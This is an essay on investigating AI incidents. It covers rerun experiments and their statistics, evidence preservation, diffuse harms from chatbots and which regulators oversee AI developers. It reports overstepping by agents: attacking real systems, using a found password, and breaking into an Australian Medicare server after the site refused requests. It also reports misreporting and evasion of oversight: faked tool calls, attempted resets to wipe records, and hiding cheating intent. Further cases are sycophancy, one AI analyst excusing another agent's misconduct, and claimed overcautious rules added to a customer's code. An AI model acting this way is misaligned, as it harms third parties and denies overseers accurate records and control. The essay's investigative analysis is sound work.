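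Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a similar problem when they analysed a benchmark of attacks on agents. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all the benchmark's tasks, so the figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design rather than any greater danger from those replies.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, judged diagnoses by whether the corrections they led to made the agent succeed. They gave 13 AI models the transcripts of 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online retailer. Each model had to pick one step and replace the agent's action there with a better one. Software then restored the exact situation before that step, and the same agent continued five times from the new action. As a control, the agent also continued five times from its original action, since an agent sometimes succeeds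 on a second try anyway.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a repair that worked. The improvement is respectable for a single changed action, and it is much better evidence than agreement with a human reader. But, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a repair can work without addressing the original cause. For example, a stricter check at the bank would have prevented the $48,000 loss, but the agent would have been just as likely to use the next password it found.

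### Running the situation again

Investigators can test a suspected cause by rerunning the situation many times, then changing one element and rerunning it the same number of times. They might delete a deadline from the instructions, remove a password file from the test environment, or swap in a checkpoint (a version of the model saved earlier in training).

Call the failure rate with the suspected cause p1 and the rate without it p0. The attributable share is the proportion of failures that would not have happened without the suspected cause:

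attributable share = (p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose the agent uses the manager's password in 12 of 400 runs with the deadline and 3 of 400 without it. The rates are 3% and 0.75%, so the deadline's attributable share is (3 − 0.75) / 3, or 75%.

That result depends on only 15 failures. The difference between the rates is 2.25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.96 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.1 points. The deadline probably matters, but perhaps only a little. The share is even less certain, since the usual method for a ratio gives a range of about 12% to 93%. With four times as many runs and the same failure rates, that range would narrow to between 53% and 87%.

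Testing more possible causes also makes a false positive more likely. If investigators test 20 changes that make no difference, about one will look like a cause by chance at the 5% significance level. They should therefore choose the main possible causes before testing, and repeat any surprising result with new runs.

The cause of a rare failure is even harder to establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n clean runs is about 3/n. Suppose the investigators delete the password file and see no failures in 400 runs. The true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, the same rate they observed after removing the deadline. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs.

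Doing this for long tasks takes a lot of running time. According to Anthropic, each run in its 2026 security incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 30,000 runs would take about 34 years of running time, although a developer can do many runs at once.

Restarting a run partway through takes much less compute than rerunning it in full. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage the information they work from, adds that full reruns are hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method keeps the earlier steps fixed and changes only what the model sees at one decision.

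The measured effect of the deadline depends on where the investigators restart. If the deadline led the agent to search shared folders, restarting after it had found the password would make the deadline seem to have had almost no effect. To measure the full effect, the investigators would have to restart before the search began.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest several edits to what the agent sees of its own past, including:

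- Correct an earlier error.
- Keep a statement word for word but attribute it to somebody else.
- Replace part of the record with harmless text of the same length.
- Insert an error that wasn't there.

The harmless text is a control, because any edit might change the agent's behaviour a little. Changing the apparent source of a claim can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was relabelled so that it no longer appeared as their own thought.

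They also warn that a restored situation may not match the original. In one test, they saved 24 situations from a benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a scripted set of actions. The restored runs differed from the original in nine of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of the same situation always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed these differences.

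The saved files left out the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored run matched. The test didn't involve a real model, and the final scores were the same either way, so the practical effect is unknown. But investigators could easily compare a few unedited reruns with the original before drawing conclusions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier study of this kind that reported such a comparison.

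### What reruns have shown so far

Anthropic's assessment of its models' attacks on real systems is probably the best practical example. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable. When researchers restarted the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

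Claude Mythos 5 responded differently, since clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what it did unless the evidence was unmistakable.

These results suggest that two incidents that looked alike need different fixes, which nobody could have learned from the transcripts alone. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. A clear list of permitted targets might have stopped Opus 4.7, but it would have been a much less reliable safeguard with Mythos 5.

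Tracing behaviour back to training is harder. If the invoice agent's failure rate jumps from 0.75% to 3% between two checkpoints, something in that stage of training is a likely cause. But one stage can include many different tasks, and finding the one responsible may mean repeating the training without it. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced such reasoning in a separate test, but this doesn't show that a lack of those exercises caused the problem.

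### Missing models and unreliable records

Investigators can't rerun a model without access to it, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. Customers have a similar problem when a developer replaces the version they were using. Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on somebody else's servers, so investigators would have to compare failure rates over many runs.

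The best remedy is to preserve the model. GovAI has called for rules on what developers must keep after an incident, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan provide much of the detail. They want developers to be able to give investigators the same version of the model in the same software environment, perhaps on the developer's premises. A reasonable rule would have the developer, as soon as it discovers a serious incident, stop all automatic deletion and set aside:

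- the model, recent checkpoints and the exact settings
- complete transcripts, with the time of each action
- the scaffolding, the tools and the files the agent could reach
- the log of changes to the model and its software
- internal messages and approvals connected with the run

Storing a model costs very little compared with training one. The main objection to keeping a model is security, since a dangerous model is worth stealing. But a developer can encrypt a model and still preserve it, provided that somebody keeps the key and the law specifies when investigators may use it.

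Ordinary use needs a different rule, because no developer will keep every conversation for ever. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose keeping complete logs for a fixed period, and for longer if an investigation looks likely or if agents do risky things such as handling money. According to their paper, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its rules. Thirty days may be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest security incident, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan suggest limiting who can get such agreements.

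Even without a new law, insurers could press companies to keep evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A company that had deleted its logs would then struggle to get paid. This would probably work better on businesses that use agents than on the largest developers, which can afford to absorb many losses. The paper also reports that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, and insurers can't attach conditions to claims for losses they don't cover.

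Even records that look complete can be wrong. In the faked tool calls that Wijk and colleagues found, the agent set up a background process that replaced a command with a hidden one, so the transcript showed a command that had never run. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had reset and wiped recent activity. Some agents tried to trigger a reset on purpose, though the investigators saw no sign that any succeeded. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

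The remedy is a second set of records that the agent can't alter. Network equipment, the payment system and the bank would each have evidence of the fake invoice. Investigators can take a random sample of events from one source and look for them in another, as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board. This measures how much is missing, which is more useful than a developer's assurance that nothing is missing. It works only if the agent can't reach the second source, and the message board at OpenAI may have been within its reach.

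Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the companies that deploy an agent may not be able to monitor everything users give it, and that the memory systems in many agents may not be good enough to trace who did what. When several agents work together, one can act on a false statement that another has since deleted.

### AI analysts and stated reasons

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read OpenAI's transcripts. The model produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and they had to accept much of it without checking it.

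A second opinion from the same model is a poor safeguard. After Sol failed to make clear that one agent's code submission was malicious, the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case. It replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents taking part in the attack.

Better prompts helped Wijk and colleagues somewhat. Investigators could also use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample. Removing the agent's reasoning first may help too, as it did with Anthropic's monitor. Investigators should plant some transcripts with known misconduct among the rest to measure how much the analyst misses.

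Tests of AI analysts also need care. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that an analyst that always blames the last step agrees with the official answer 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests. In their own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17 points. They also compared explaining failures with preventing them, and found that GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five models at intervening during a run. A developer shouldn't assume that the model that best explains past failures will be the best monitor.

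The agent's own explanation is the evidence reviewers are most tempted to trust, and it needs the most caution. There are still good reasons to read it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the most advanced models at four developers relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, because their design prevents long chains of reasoning without it. An agent planning a complicated attack therefore probably has to write down some of the plan. METR also found that existing monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though people could fool or disable some of these systems.

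But a model's stated plan can be accurate while its stated motive is false. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but also wrote several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. That suggests the belief in a simulation had little effect on its actions. Anthropic also analysed the model's internal activity, but describes that evidence as weak.

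Investigators can treat a model's stated reason as one possible explanation and test it by changing the evidence it depends on. If the invoice agent writes that it used the password because the manager would have approved anyway, they can rerun the task with an added email in which she refuses to approve the invoice. If the agent uses the password just as often, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

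Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. The records a developer preserves should therefore show whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text itself.

### Whether to look for a root cause

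Some researchers doubt that "root cause" is a useful idea for these systems. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a review of methods for running agents, argues that one fault can have several intertwined causes in the computer system, the model and the software that coordinates them. Investigating each cause separately would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, may have been such a case. The company said that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination.

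Suppose the investigators establish that the invoice agent never breaks the rule without the password file. The file's attributable share is then 100%, and the deadline's is still 75%. The shares add up to 175% because many of the failures needed both.

In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), Jaineet Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility among interacting steps. The same method can divide it between the file and the deadline. Removing the deadline first lowers the failure rate by 2.25 percentage points, and removing it after the file makes no difference. The deadline's share is the average of the two, 1.125 points, or 37.5% of the total 3-point fall. The file accounts for the other 62.5%. This division is consistent, but Shah has tested his system only on artificial examples. The division also doesn't help much in deciding what to fix, since deleting the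 file is easy and would prevent every failure by this route.

The critics are right that a report naming one root cause will often mislead, but a developer that doesn't investigate causes can't know whether its fix will work. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, a faulty test setup, it might only have sealed the test environment. The model would still have tended to take reckless actions to finish a task, and it might later have been used somewhere that needs an internet connection.

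The survey's argument also supports more testing. It warns that repairing one part of an agent system can cause unexpected changes elsewhere, so developers need to check a repair over many interactions. They can hardly do that without measuring how often the failure happened before and after the repair.

A review can therefore report the measured effect of each contributing condition, with its uncertainty, instead of searching for a single root cause. Developers should fix permissions, network connections and approval rules immediately, since they can do so without knowing why the model acted as it did. Claiming to have fixed the model requires stronger evidence. Reruns can provide some of it, but when Anthropic tested newer models in a copy of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. So the company couldn't be sure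 how they would behave on a real network.

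## Harms spread over many users that no one can total

Rerun experiments start from a particular failure, but some faults in deployed models never produce one. If a popular model gets slightly worse, millions of people may each be harmed slightly, but no one totals the harm and most never find out. A review modelled on those of bank failures would never begin, because it needs a counted loss.

### Why the harm is hard to count

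Small losses can add up to a large one without anybody noticing. Suppose an update to a coding assistant wastes 30 seconds a day for each of 10 million programmers. That comes to about 83,000 hours a day, or $2.5 million at $30 an hour. At that rate, the loss would reach the $50 million threshold for a bank review in 20 days. But no programmer would complain about 30 seconds, so the developer would have to guess the delay when deciding whether to hold a review. If the true delay were three seconds, reaching the threshold would take 200 days.

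In a November 2026 dispute, Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Anthropic's Claude of adding rules to Keeper's software that ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone. He said this had affected about 6.5% of members, according to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*. Keeper noticed only when it audited the code with a Google model. A member who got slightly worse matches would have had no reason to suspect the software.

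Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging another part of Keeper's software, but he had not released the logs behind that claim. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied any sabotage. He said Claude can follow rules it has set for itself too rigidly during long tasks, which Anthropic calls "overcaution", and that several models behave similarly. If so, other customers may have similar changes in their code without knowing it.

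Rare, serious harm is hard to count for a different reason. Every year some people have a psychotic episode or take their own lives, whether or not they use a chatbot. If a model causes a few more cases, they look much like the rest.

Slow changes in what people believe, or in how much they depend on a chatbot, don't happen on a particular date. Someone might spend a little less time with friends each month for two years and feel content. If most people use the same few models, researchers will also struggle to find an unaffected group for comparison.

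### The GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good postmortem for a service outage.

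The second account explains how the training changed. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. During training, it scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its information was.

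Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

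The update then passed OpenAI's checks:

- Automated tests. Scores for maths, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- Safety tests. These mainly looked for direct harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but OpenAI did not treat general misbehaviour by the model as a reason to block a release.
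- Expert testers. Staff who spend time talking to each new model didn't name sycophancy as a problem, though the company had been discussing the risk for a while. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.
- User trials. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

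OpenAI had good numbers but uneasy testers, and it chose to release the update. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see a problem, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would announce subtle updates, having released this one without notice. These sensible fixes address a management decision as well as a fault in training.

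But neither account estimates the harm, though about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI didn't say how many people received such answers, how many were already unwell, or whether anyone acted on what they read. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored could also be sycophantic, and restoring it did not settle whether it was safe. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its consumer app until February 2026.

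### What OpenAI has measured

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI roughly estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. The table lists these estimates and converts them into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

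| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | About 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, counting explicit signs only | 0.05%, counting explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | About 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 1.2 million |

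The rows overlap, because one person may show several signs, so nobody should add them together.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used them to detect such conversations in ordinary use. Detection is difficult when the condition is rare. Suppose that 30 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis. A system that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 46 others will report 70, or 0.07%. About two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, even though it was right about more than 99.9% of the healthy users. OpenAI accepts that its system produces some false alarms, but it did not publish a rate for them with these estimates. The system may also have missed people who hid their distress.

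OpenAI also said that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in these conversations than the August version. This is encouraging, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad answers remain. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of such conversations with bad answers if the old model answered badly in 10% of them, but 0.35% if it did so in 1%.

The new model also gave satisfactory answers in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the old one. But OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who judged the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

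Later figures will be hard to compare with these. OpenAI warned that its methods would change, so a fall from 0.15% to 0.12% could mean that fewer users were in distress or that the company had changed a definition. The company has since said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. That figure gives some idea of how many people might see bad medical advice, but it doesn't measure how many actually see it.

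None of these estimates measures harm caused by ChatGPT. A high share of suicidal users could mean that the chatbot makes people worse, or only that people who are already in distress often look for someone to talk to. The chatbot might even prevent some deaths by directing people to a crisis line. To estimate the harm, a reviewer would need to know how many users are at risk, how often the model answers them badly, and how much a bad answer changes what happens to them. OpenAI has published estimates of the number at risk and of the relative improvement in its answers. The effect of a bad answer is the hardest of the three to measure and matters most.

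### What the lawsuits can establish

Most public evidence of severe harm comes from lawsuits. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists others that blame ChatGPT for a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University.

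Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but closely related complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company failed to protect vulnerable users, including children and elderly people, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

OpenAI denies that it is to blame. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death, if the death could be attributed to any cause.

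Some lawsuits offer much better evidence than others that a model caused the harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026, and her family says a later test found far too little of the drug in her body. The claims are unproven, but if the records support them, doctors can explain how following the plan could have killed her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model.

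A lawsuit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib depends more on ruling out other explanations. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), his family's lawyers say he was healthy, ChatGPT had led him into conversations presenting death as freedom, and police found no family or emotional cause. Their claims deserve investigation, but some people who never used a chatbot also die by suicide without any cause their families can identify.

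The suits may make public a lot of evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and what the company knew, but they can't show how common the harm is. Families sue when they find the conversations, suspect a connection and can get a lawyer, so 33 suits could be most of the serious cases or a tiny fraction of them.

### Why a small rise in risk disappears

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot for a year, and 14 in every 100,000 would have had some serious event, such as a suicide, without it. The expected total is 14,000. Now suppose that the chatbot raises everyone's risk by 2%:

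- Expected events without the chatbot: 100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000
- Extra events: 14,000 × 0.02 = 280
- Expected events with the chatbot: 14,280

An accident that killed 280 people would lead to a major investigation. But an investigator who picked one of the 14,280 cases at random would have about a 2% chance of picking one that the chatbot caused. Reading the conversations might help in a case like the one Wan's parents describe, but most conversations would not contain such a specific instruction.

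This is also a problem in US civil courts, where plaintiffs generally must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Statistics alone could satisfy that test only if the chatbot had more than doubled the risk, which would mean over 14,000 extra events.

An investigator could instead compare the total with the number expected, but an error of only 2% in the background rate is enough to hide the whole effect or create a false one. If the true rate was 14.28 and not 14, the total would still be 14,280 even if the chatbot caused no suicides. Errors of that size are very likely, since a chatbot's users differ from the general population in age, health and wealth, and suicide rates change from year to year.

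The GPT-4o update would have been harder still to assess, because it lasted only about five days. With 500 million users and the same invented background rate, about 960 events would have occurred in that time without the update. A 2% rise would add 19, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 31.

A small average rise can hide a large rise in one group. Suppose all 280 extra events happened among one million people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day. They would have had 420 events, three times the expected 140. Investigators could easily see this if they knew who the heavy users were. But heavy users might already have been three times as likely to have such an event, which would make 420 normal for them, so investigators also need a fair comparison.

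### What medicine does instead

Drug and vaccine regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They combine several methods, because each one misses something.

Adverse-event reports are the cheapest way to look for harms spread over many users. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, traces the US system to a 1937 medicine that killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, drug companies have had to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. A report doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction. Analysts look for an unusual number of similar reports.

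This works best when the harm is uncommon and follows soon after the treatment. In 1999, 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies led US health officials to recommend suspending use of a new rotavirus vaccine. It works much less well for heart attacks or depression, which doctors see every day and have no particular reason to blame on a drug.

A similar system for chatbots would miss many harms. People under-report to voluntary systems even in medicine, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, and a doctor knows what drugs a patient takes but may never ask about chatbots. According to the complaint in the Wan case, the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, so a search of official causes of death would not have pointed to ChatGPT. Publicity can also distort report counts. If people report 1% of the 14,280 events in the example, officials get 143 reports. If news coverage then raises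 the share to 2%, the number of reports doubles even though the chatbot is no more dangerous.

Still, Sidhu and colleagues say outside reports are often the only way for developers to learn of diffuse harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what happened. They suggest pesticide incident reporting as a model, because farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all supply information. For chatbots, the equivalents might be crisis lines, schools, psychiatric wards and coroners.

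Researchers can account for the background rate directly by using a comparison group. In a drug trial, they randomly assign some patients to the new drug and others to a placebo, so both groups should have the same background risk. Developers already do something similar when they give an update to a random sample of users. The trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked it, but a better trial would also have measured how often the model endorsed a delusion or a reckless plan.

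Measuring deaths this way would be very difficult. Suppose a developer gave an update to a random half of its 100 million users for a year. If the update raised the risk of death by 2%, about 7,140 people in that half would die, compared with 7,000 in the other, and a gap of 140 could easily arise by chance. Only a rise of about 5% or more would usually be detectable. The developer would also need health records for every user. Comparing something far more common, such as bad answers, makes more sense, although a bad answer isn't the same as an injury.

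Regulators also monitor selected sites closely. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US government programme, uses a limited set of health-care organisations' records of who had each vaccine and who later fell ill. Gailmard and colleagues write that it finds problems faster because it checks the data continuously. The FDA's Sentinel system, which also uses existing health data, started with a narrow set of adverse events and expanded as its infrastructure improved.

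A case-control study is probably the most promising way to study these harms in chatbots. A group of hospitals could ask every patient admitted with a first psychotic episode about chatbot use, ask similar patients with other conditions the same questions, and ask both groups for permission to read their conversations. The results would show whether heavy use was more common among people with psychosis, but not whether it began before the psychosis, though dated conversations would help establish the order.

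The hospitals would lack usage data. The developer knows which model each person used and for how long, but usually not what happened to them. Linking hospital records to usage data raises serious privacy concerns, so it would need consent and an independent organisation to hold the data. Volunteers alone wouldn't be enough to study the rarest harms. At 14 events per 100,000 people a year, a panel of 200,000 volunteers would have about 28 events a year.

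A regulator can also review a whole class of products. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking a drug showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA then required its strongest warning on all antidepressants.

A class review of chatbots could collect the same data from several developers on emotional reliance, or on models trained with thumbs-up feedback. Pooling the data would help reveal effects too small to detect in one company's data, and no developer would look bad for being the only one to answer. But chatbots change much faster than drugs. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Reviewers would have to record which version each person used, and the results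 might not apply to the next version.

### Substitutes for a loss threshold

A reviewer who can't count the loss needs another reason to begin. The table compares three possible triggers.

| Trigger | What would start a review | The GPT-4o update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a rate | A measured behaviour, or complaints about it, rises by more than a published amount | Only if somebody had been measuring sycophancy | The developer may choose the measure and later redefine it |
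| Number of people exposed | A known fault reaches more than a set number of users | Yes, as soon as OpenAI withdrew it | Nearly every fault in a popular model qualifies |
| Scheduled thematic review | A date in the calendar | Too late to limit the update's effects, though it could examine similar training later | It is slow, and somebody has to choose the topics |

The repetition trigger described earlier relies on changes in rates, which are informative only if the rates are measured consistently. A developer improving its detection system should run the old and new systems side by side for a few months, so that outsiders can tell a real change from one caused by the new method. It should also report absolute rates, because a rise from 1% to 2% of conversations matters far more than a rise from one in a million to two in a million, although both rates double.

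The number of people exposed is much easier to establish, often within a day. Using that number alone would trigger far too many reviews, since hundreds of millions of people may use every update to ChatGPT. It would work better combined with evidence that something went wrong. For example, a developer could be required to review any behavioural fault that reached ten million people if it also withdrew the update or had overruled its own testers. The GPT-4o update would have met both conditions.

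Scheduled reviews are the only trigger here that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a fault, so they are the best choice for slow changes in belief or dependence. An official might examine emotional reliance on all large chatbots every two years, whether or not there had been a scandal. But two years is a long time in this industry, so scheduled reviews should supplement the quicker triggers.

### Reviewing harm that nobody has shown

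All three triggers could lead to reviews of harm that doesn't exist. Reviewers might spend years on a fear based on a few tragic stories, and a developer could suffer bad publicity because an official opened a review. A mistaken warning can also do damage. After the FDA's warning about antidepressants, doctors prescribed fewer of them to young people, and researchers still disagree about whether this led to more suicide attempts. A review that frightened people away from chatbots might harm users who benefit from them.

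Gailmard and colleagues also argue that mandatory reporting should begin with narrowly defined, severe events, because broad rules can overwhelm officials with poor reports. Reporting most diffuse harm would then be voluntary.

These are good reasons to keep the first stage of a review short and private, but weaker reasons not to review at all, because requiring proof of harm first would exclude the cases that only a review can settle. Better data can also clear a product, since, as Gailmard and colleagues note, reports may show that some harms are less common than people feared. Developers accused of causing a wave of psychosis would benefit from a credible study that found they had not. Without one, the public will judge chatbots mainly from lawsuits, which concentrate on the worst cases.

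When a review finds no effect, its report should state the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. In the example with 100 million users, a year-long trial could easily miss 280 extra events. Its report should therefore say that the smallest increase it could reliably have detected was about 5%, so that readers don't take the result as proof that there was no effect.

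## Who is reviewed when no single supervisor is responsible

Investigators can judge a supervisor only by what it was required to do. The FDIC had to examine and score First Republic Bank, so investigators reviewing the bank's failure could consider whether FDIC examiners should have lowered the score. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. No Australian body had a duty to examine OpenAI's models, so investigators reviewing Australia's supervision of the company would have had no agency to assess.

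An agency's powers don't always match its duties. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand a company's documents, but it doesn't have to check how developers test their models, so it hasn't neglected a duty if it never does. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but can't inspect the evidence behind them, so if it accepts a misleading report, it may have had no way of knowing that the report was misleading.

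### Who can inspect a frontier developer

The table shows the main powers in late 2026.

| Body | Can it inspect or demand evidence? | Does it receive incident reports? | Must it supervise the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not under the reporting law | Yes | It must review the reports |
| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena, if they suspect a breach of state law | Not routinely; Illinois' will from 2027 | No |
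| FTC | Yes, mostly to protect consumers and competition | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models | Only by agreement | Only if a developer chooses to share them | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests models | Only by agreement | Only if a developer chooses to share them | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes: it can demand documents and test models | Yes | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
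| Sector regulators, such as those for banks and aviation | Yes, at the companies they regulate and sometimes at those companies' suppliers | Yes, about their own industries | Only the use of AI in their industries |

The EU AI Office comes closest to a bank supervisor. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But the EU's rules may not cover unreleased research models, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

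The two testing institutes probably understand the models best but have the least authority. In a filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer describes the institutes' tests as a collaboration, alongside work by private groups such as METR. A review can't fault an institute for not carrying out an inspection it had no right to make.

State attorneys general can act more forcefully, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of them threatened "decisive action" three weeks after the attack. Their account of the attack relied on public reporting.

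OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Working with these agencies doesn't make any of them responsible for the company as a whole.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never intended to release. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement.

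The agent had trouble finding the spending figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to send commands to the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It used this access to read internal files and source code, still looking for the figures.

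Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages. They are in Australian time.

- 19 June (18 June in the United States). The agent enters the server at around 4 or 5 in the morning.
- 12 August. By this date, OpenAI's security staff have recorded the breach internally. They found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which OpenAI began after the attack on Hugging Face.
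- 10 September. At 2.42 am, OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
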